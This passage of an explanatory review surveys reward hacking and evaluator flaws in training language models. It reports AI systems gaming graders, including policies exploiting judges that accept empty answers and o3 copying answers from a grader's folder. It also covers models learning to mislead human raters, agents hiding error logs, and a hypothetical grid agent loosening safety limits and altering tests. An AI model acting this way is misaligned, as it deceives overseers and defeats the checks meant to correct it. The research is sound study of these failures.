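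Finding leaky tasks, whose tests accept incorrect programs, takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a larger suite. On tasks with any such solutions, 45.9 percent of the programs rewarded during training later failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1 percent on the remaining tasks. Repairing the 18 leakiest test suites would remove about half of these false passes.

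Extra data can help if it adds tests to each problem, because that changes the grader, but not if it only adds problems with equally weak tests. Even so, *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents on long projects, found that richer tests narrowed the gap between visible and held-out test results on some projects and left it almost unchanged on others. On a C compiler, they widened the gap by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands. More tests seem to help most when the agent can already write the correct program but the old tests didn't require it.

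### Answer checkers

Programs that compare a final answer with a known solution mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers such checkers accept are right, but that the checkers accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, that share falls to 35 to 58 percent. Results also depend heavily on settings, with four configurations of common checkers accepting between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites.

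Answer checkers can also be too lenient. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Others check the wrong property. In a set of logic puzzles, a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels. Models learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74 percent of hard puzzles. The checker judged the labels correctly, so more puzzles of the same kind would still reward listing.

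### AI judges that accept empty answers

AI judges more often err by accepting bad responses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3-70B accepted responses consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought process:" 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 percent of the time. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94.26 percent of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In a separate study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

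These are older judges, but some newer ones have similar flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7 percent of mathematics problems. Another recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each of their 14 kinds of fake answer on at most 1.5 percent of problems.

They predicted which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4 percent of responses and that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 1 percent and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner. This prediction was correct in all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold.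 Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in only six.

The judges' accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit them. One judge agreed with the correct grade 97.9 percent of the time, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3 percent, but policies exploited it in only one run.

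These experiments don't show how often exploitation arises naturally. The starting policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples of them. In the main runs, about a quarter of the training examples contained the patterns, although the rule also worked when less than 4 percent did. Without such examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

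The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. When a policy rarely finds the right answer, a fake answer that the judge accepts is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group, so the algorithm reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. A developer who moves to harder problems as the policy improves may therefore make a fixed judge easier to exploit.

Stronger policies can also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a judge without access to the correct answer rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's.

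A judge that scores against a rubric can also be wrong because the rubric omits something important. In the work on rubric-based training mentioned at the start, among the criteria that a weak medical judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 percent. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but this did not make the rubric a better description of a good answer.

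### Why some studies find imperfect graders harmless

Some researchers conclude that imperfect graders are good enough, while others report that grading errors ruin training. Gupta and Joshi found that differences in the kind of error explain most of these conflicts. The reassuring results generally come from randomly flipped grades, while the collapses mostly come from graders that accept wrong answers containing a feature the policy can learn to produce. Errors tied to particular problems, like Zhang's leaky tests, are systematic but give the policy nothing general to exploit, and they affect training much as random errors do.

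An experiment with planted errors supports the same distinction. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven graders, each with a fault at one stage, and scored every output with an exact grader. Training against one of the overly lenient graders lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and training against another lowered it even more.

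Whether a policy exploits a grader's errors also depends on the policy's habits, which training data can create. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated by exploiting the test program. Two Qwen models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Adding examples can therefore make exploitation more likely if nobody has checked them for cheating.

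Another weakness of the evidence is that 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The experiments with random errors showed that these models can improve at mathematics even when rewards don't depend on correctness. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama models gained little or got worse.

### Repairing the grader

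The natural remedy for a flawed grader is to fix it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested this with 13 AI models working as agents on data and programming tasks. In one task, which required extracting certain identifiers from a large log file, OpenAI's o3 found a folder intended for the grader and copied the answers from it. After Thaman removed the folder from the agent's file system, o3 did the task properly.

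Hardening the environment cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs. The hardening combined restricted file access, protected evaluation files, checks on intermediate steps and randomized intermediate outputs. Task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. This is strong evidence that ordinary precautions stop the exploits agents already use. However, none of the models had trained in the hardened environment, so they had no chance to learn ways around it. On harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes, all 13 models cheated more, and o3's rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve.

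Developers can look for flaws in a grader before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes running the same outputs through a grader and a stricter one, then examining those that only the weaker grader accepts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) also automates the repairs, by alternating between attacking a grader and patching it. The patches need checking too, as Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9 percent of repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

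Fixing one flaw in a grader is rarely enough. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when asked to cheat, succeeded on 22 percent of 1,860 tasks. They often found several different exploits for the same task, so the search for exploits has to be repeated after each fix. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited, the policy switched to a different one after only 10 or 20 steps. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers searched an AI judge's likely outputs for short strings that fooled it, then retrained the judge on them. This prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

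In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) kept training a policy while patching the rules it exploited. They built 72 simulated regulations, 32 of them based on real rules with later amendments removed. In an airline example, a traveller earned one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Without being told to look for loopholes, the policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, proposed strategies such as booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the connection.

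After each round, the researchers added a rule against every successful loophole, and strategies that broke the new rules earned nothing. On the 32 real cases, training rediscovered the loopholes behind 61.25 percent of the actual amendments. In five cases run for 100 rounds, the policy reached its best scores early but kept finding new loopholes to the end. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the policy eventually found. In three cases, the most effective restriction on training reduced the share of known loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent by making the policy's proposals less varied.

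A language model simulated the consequences of each strategy, so these results don't measure how easily a policy could exploit real institutions. They do help explain why some repairs last longer than others. Thaman's changes removed access that the exploits needed. Many of Liu and colleagues' patches addressed only the wording of a strategy, so later strategies used the same mechanism in language that complied with the new rule.

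For the logic puzzles, researchers changed the checker so that, to earn reward, an answer also had to work on an equivalent version of the puzzle. A real rule still works on that version, but a list of labels doesn't. Gupta and Joshi report that this kept the gap between training reward and true performance close to zero.

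## Human raters and what their judgements cannot reveal

Human raters' mistakes are harder to correct than gaps in a test suite, which a developer can usually fix by adding a test. This is because developers mostly rely on raters for tasks that no program can check, where mistakes are difficult to see. Two well-studied failures, long-windedness and flattery, come partly from these mistakes and partly from what reward models wrongly infer from the raters' choices.

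### Long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a policy's reward gain in training comes from answer length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three sets of comparisons, sorted the answers into bins of similar length, and checked how much the reward had risen within each bin.

| Comparisons | How often the longer answer won | Correlation between learned reward and length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
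|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, judged by people | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange answers, ranked by votes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53.4% |
| Dialogues with computer-generated preferences | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27.2% |

On the web questions, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model strongly favoured longer answers. The policy's answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average, and almost all of its extra reward came from that growth. On most comparisons, the reward model gave neither answer a clear advantage. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

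Discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often removed much of the correlation between reward and length. On Stack Exchange, the correlation fell to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred them 57 percent of the time. But on the web questions the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing, and on the dialogues the correlation barely changed. Adding comparisons worked better. When the researchers added pairs in which an answer to the question beat an answer to a different question, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 and accuracy did not fall.

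These experiments can't show what raters think of padding, because longer answers often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effects of features such as length, jargon, vagueness and lists by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. They then compared which versions people and reward models chose. Across the features, exaggeration correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' (0.36). The exception was lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did.

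They then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists, because the new data trained the reward models to penalize lists, which people like.

Unlimited data would stop the reward model from exaggerating what raters prefer, so that exaggeration is coverage error. It would not remove any undeserved credit that the raters themselves give to long answers. The crowdworkers in Dubois and colleagues' experiments favoured longer answers, but nobody has measured how much of that preference the extra content justified.

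Developers can also overcorrect for a preference for verbosity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, including some trained on data curated to remove that preference, but the biases were not always in the same direction.

Penalising length can also replace a length bias with another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The researchers proved that no score on a fixed set of outputs can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the testers know the true reward of every output in the set. Testers can only see the difference in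 outputs from the newly trained policy. None of the 30 published debiasing efforts the researchers surveyed had reported the evidence needed to make this distinction.

### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than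 about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to favour truthful responses.

The researchers then tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. For each, crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the misconception with an explanation and a persuasive response that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had no internet access to check the claims. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so when they chose the wrong response, it had convinced them rather than flattered them.

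The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, preferring the persuasive falsehood to the explained correction for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues note that if people did prefer the truthful responses, collecting more human feedback could improve the reward model. This is equivalent to the unlimited-data test. More judgements would help with misconceptions that the workers can spot, but would reinforce the error for those that fool most of them.

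Later evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement depends heavily on who they are and what the developer asks them to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how strongly each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more validating response than the less validating one.

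| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had asked the question | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for validation concerned true claims, where agreeing is the right response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data can still teach a reward model that agreement earns reward in general. Comparisons in which users are plainly wrong would help to remove that shortcut. The 23.4-point preference among Chatbot Arena voters, however, concerns false claims, and more votes from the same people would only measure it more precisely.

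Even a small preference of this kind affects training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light optimization makes a policy agree more with users' false beliefs if the agreeing responses it already gives earn a higher average reward than its corrections. Other things being equal, the change is largest when the policy initially agrees about as often as it corrects. The change is small when the policy almost never agrees, because there are few agreeing responses to reinforce.

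In practice, optimization has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences in that stage can't be the only cause.

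The best-known public case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

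OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on users before launching it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but that the company went ahead because users rated it well. A larger trial of the same kind would presumably have produced the same result with more confidence. The company's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. By that explanation, most of the failure was evaluator error, because a thumbs-up records how users feel about a reply when they read it.

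### Can training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Flattery exploits a taste that raters already have. A policy might also learn to make its mistakes harder to notice, so that raters become less accurate as training proceeds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and another against a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. In the second task, they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people checking programs in a pilot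 study had written only 2.4 simple tests each on average.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
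|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters hadn't become careless. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the raters thought of. On the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and fooled raters far less often.

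A later re-examination weakens the conclusion considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage. The policy received only a fragment of it during training, and in about 87 percent of cases the fragment didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't identify it, and the policy could learn little except persuasion.

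Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the whole passage and switched to a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. They didn't repeat the human study, the programming runs or the runs with the task-specific reward model, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

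The re-examination doesn't change the finding that real people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment shows what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, so it is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. After training on feedback, over 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common in a simulated marketplace.

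### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who review an agent's work often see only a summary, a log or a screenshot, and have to guess the rest. The missing passages are an extreme case of this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) works out what training on judgements made this way leads to. It assumes that raters know what they want and judge each episode by what they believe happened, given what they saw.

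Suppose an agent installs software, and a working installation is worth 10 points and a broken one nothing. Raters see only the log. From experience, they estimate a 90 percent chance of success when the log is clean and 20 percent when it shows errors, so they give these logs 9 and 2 points. An honest agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time and logs errors whenever it fails averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 points. An agent that hides the error messages earns 9 every time, even if it succeeds only half the time.

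Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, in which an agent puts effort into looking good that should have gone into the task. Suppose a second agent always succeeds but works silently, so raters see nothing and give it 6 points. If it prints a detailed progress report, raters will be certain it succeeded and give it 9, even though the report takes up 1 point's worth of the user's time and so lowers the agent's true value from 10 to 9.

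They prove that if the policy the raters score highest isn't truly the best one, it must show at least one of these two faults compared with the best policy. The reason is simple. For any policy, on average:

believed value = true value + overestimates − underestimates

If raters believe a policy has a higher value than the best policy when its true value is lower, they must either overestimate its value more than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

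More judgements don't help, because raters who see the same clean log give the same score whether or not the installation works. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that an evaluator which discards information puts different behaviours in the same class, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal reward.

If the software kept failing after clean logs, raters would eventually lower their 90 percent estimate. They would be learning from the failures, which provide new information about outcomes that another hundred clean logs would not.

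Lang and colleagues themselves supply a better objection. If the developer knows exactly what the raters saw and what they believed, the true values can sometimes be recovered. Let s be the value of success and f the value of failure. The two scores in the example give two equations:

0.9s + 0.1f = 9

0.2s + 0.8f = 2

The two equations have only one solution, s = 10 and f = 0, so the developer could reward success itself if the training system can observe it. But this works only if the developer is right about the raters' beliefs, which no number of scores can confirm. The method also fails if both logs leave raters with the same belief, because the developer then has only one equation for two unknowns. Lang and colleagues show that in some settings this kind of ambiguity remains even with a perfect model of the raters' beliefs.

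### A model that predicts what people would believe

Perhaps the AI system knows whether the installation worked, and developers could train it to tell them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through cameras and train part of the system, called the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which reports what the system knows, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage.

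The argument runs as follows:

1. The training labels record what people believe after they have looked at the evidence.
2. The human simulator predicts those beliefs, so it matches every label.
3. The direct translator matches a label only if the people were right.
4. So no set of labels can favour the translator, and every mistaken label favours the simulator.
5. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the simulator says that the diamond is safe.

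The problem resembles the shortcuts in earlier sections, where two rules fitted the same data and a suitable counterexample could distinguish them. Here the counterexamples are the cases that fool people, so human raters would label them wrongly. Leaving out every doubtful case avoids the wrong labels, but both rules then fit the remaining data equally well.

When both rules fit the labels equally well, which one a model learns depends on which is easier to learn, and that could be the translator. A capable system may already represent whether the diamond is there, whereas predicting a person's conclusion also requires a model of the person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu take this possibility seriously, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. If the system represents the world in terms very unlike human concepts, translating could be harder than imitating a person, whose reasoning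 the system may have modelled anyway. The argument shows only that the labels don't determine which reporter training would produce.

People with better cameras or more time could also correctly label some cases that would otherwise have fooled them. These labels rule out a simulator of the original raters, but not a simulator of the better-equipped ones. Still, each improvement leaves fewer cases in which the simulator gives a wrong answer, and for many practical tasks the number left may be small enough to tolerate.

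### The same choices from different goals

Both of these arguments assume that raters judge well when they know the facts. A more basic problem arises without that assumption. It is the one in Christiano's example of the lookup table, which did not separate mistakes from intended actions. Suppose raters reliably pick flattering answers. At least three explanations fit:

| What the raters want | How they choose |
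|---|---|
| Agreement for its own sake | Correctly |
| Accurate answers | Flattery sways them |
| To be contradicted | They always pick what they want least |

The last is absurd, but it predicts the same votes as the others, so no further vote could rule it out. Ferrara and colleagues' result about biases that every annotator shares is an example.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, which turns goals into actions. For any behaviour, many pairs of planner and reward fit it perfectly.

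Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, but the paper shows that simplicity doesn't help here. One can always assume a perfectly rational planner and a reward for doing whatever the person does, which takes hardly more words than describing the behaviour itself. Assuming a perfectly irrational planner and the opposite reward is almost as simple. The true explanation may well be more complicated, because it has to specify the person's goals and all their biases.

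People infer one another's goals every day, but Armstrong and Mindermann would say that this relies on shared assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone has to assume it is sincere and well informed. But the argument only rules out learning without any assumptions. A few modest assumptions, such as that people choose better when they have more time, would exclude the absurd explanations of behaviour and some of the plausible ones.

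Even if we know how raters choose, their comparisons may not fully determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much about the reward stays ambiguous with unlimited data from different sources, and whether that ambiguity matters. Some of it is harmless. For example, the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect which policy is best.

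Other ambiguity does affect the result. Suppose raters never make mistakes and always prefer answer A to B and B to C. Their choices fit rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0, but also rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A developer has to choose between a policy that always gives B and one that gives A or C with equal chance. Under the first set of rewards, always giving B is better, with an average reward of 1 against 0.75. Under the second, mixing A and C is better, with an average of 5 against 1. Even infinitely many choices between single answers would not show which set is correct. Some inconsistency would help, because if raters pick B over A fairly often, the two are probably close in value. That inference again depends on an assumption about how raters make mistakes.

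### Giving raters more to go on

All these arguments are about collecting more judgements of the same kind. They don't rule out changing the evaluator by giving people more time, information or help, and there is good evidence that this improves their judgements. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task also came from people, but they worked in groups of three to five with no time limit.

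Criticism written by a model can help raters notice flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people who read such criticism noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

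Debate helps when judges are missing information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used the same passages and questions as Wen and colleagues, with judges who couldn't read the passage. Two copies of a model argued for opposing answers and could quote the passage, with a program checking the quotations against the text. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had only the question. The judges still saw only part of the evidence, but each debater had a reason to show them what the other left out.

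Developers can also wait for the consequences, or simulate them. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators judge advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, and reports that models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate reactions. This addresses the weakness OpenAI identified in its thumbs-up data, but how well it works depends on how accurate the simulation is.

Another approach, which needs no new human judgements, is to build an assumption about human error into the reward. Sharma and colleagues put a user's explicit request for truthful answers in front of each dialogue before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. Best-of-n selection then produced more truthful responses. In a harder test, where the policy was told to be sycophantic, they picked the best of 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. With the ordinary reward model, about 75 percent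 of the selected responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The modified reward model did better than the ordinary one on the misconceptions overall, but much worse than the ideal judge.

Most of the evidence for critics and debate comes from tests of how well people judge a fixed set of outputs. A policy trained on assisted raters' verdicts would earn reward for any errors those raters still missed, and Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested these aids on errors subtle enough to mislead. Debate may hold up better than criticism of a finished answer, because training can strengthen both debaters at once. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but the researchers increased persuasiveness mostly by selecting the best of several arguments, which is much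 lighter optimization than a full training run.

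## Why stronger optimization worsens a fixed flaw

Critics, debate and better information can remove some of an evaluator's errors, but the errors that remain become part of the reward. Several theoretical results examine the effect of optimizing an uncorrected reward more strongly. Their conclusions range from possible harm to likely catastrophe, mostly because their assumptions differ.

### Proxies that are safe to optimize

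A developer might settle for an imperfect proxy if raising it could never lower the intended reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy *unhackable* in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above another but the intended reward ranks them in the opposite order.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because skipping the kitchen never loses more points than the robot gains by cleaning another room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

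Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so only half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. One that always cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1 but scores 0 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Unless the proxy and the intended reward weight those frequencies in effectively the same way, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. So if policies can adjust their probabilities slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does or gives them all the same score. Considering only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.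 Useful exceptions exist only for restricted sets of policies, such as a finite list.

No realistic amount of data would make a learned reward rank every policy correctly, so practically all learned rewards are hackable by this definition. But the definition is very strict, because it counts a tiny loss the same as a disaster and includes pairs of policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its proxy reward would undervalue that. Their theorem doesn't establish how likely or how large the harm would be.

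### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm can result when a reward omits something that matters. In its model, people value several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy reward counts only some of those features.

In a two-feature example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, A, and community well-being, B, and the total value is A + B. Each extra point of revenue reduces well-being by more than the last, with B = 100 − A²/20. The proxy is revenue alone.

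| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 105 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | −400 | −300 |

The first 10 points of revenue raise the total. Beyond 20 points, the total is lower than at the start, and it keeps falling as the system raises revenue further. Measuring revenue more accurately, or in more situations, would not change this.

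Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or not worthwhile, and some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters because a floor on the omitted feature limits the loss. If well-being in the example could not fall below 20, the total would never drop below 60, and with a floor of 80 the system would never do worse than at the start. The model also assumes that resources are scarce enough that raising one feature means lowering another. If better recommendations raised both revenue and well-being, omitting well-being would be harmless until those improvements ran out.

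They also prove that two changes help. One is to stop the system from affecting the omitted features at all, which is difficult when nobody has a list of them. The other is to keep updating the proxy. A developer who checked the example at 10 points of revenue would find that the next point reduces well-being by more than it is worth, and could stop there or add well-being to the reward. Updating the proxy is guaranteed to work only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

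### Why the intended reward rises first

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which it grows fastest.

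Suppose an answer can contain up to 10 facts and up to 30 sentences of filler. The proxy gives one point for each fact and each filler sentence. The intended reward also gives one point per fact, but subtracts half a point per filler sentence. Optimization starts from an empty answer and takes the steepest route:

1. It adds facts and filler at the same rate, because the proxy values them equally. At 10 of each, the proxy has reached 20 and the intended reward has risen to 5.
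2. The policy has run out of facts, so it has reached a side of the region. The only way to raise the proxy further is to slide along that side by adding filler.
3. At 30 filler sentences, the proxy is 40 and the intended reward is −5.

The proxy was equally wrong throughout, but it did no net harm early on because the policy could still improve in ways that both rewards favoured. Each new limit the policy reaches can turn it further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

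Stronger optimization doesn't always lower the intended reward. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The intended reward ended below its peak in 19.3 percent of them. Falls were less likely when the angle between the intended reward and the optimized one was small. More varied data can help if it brings a learned reward closer to the intended one, but it can't shrink the part of the angle that comes from the evaluator.

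### Can a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers rewards that depend only on outcomes and compares two agents that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, like a humanoid robot run by an untrained network, which would fall over and do little harm. The other understands the world perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary reward, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values these two agents achieve.

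They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could loosen the limits that trigger them, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. This would risk a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would probably never get a code change accepted.

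Their main theorem gives the least information about the intended reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(v, w)

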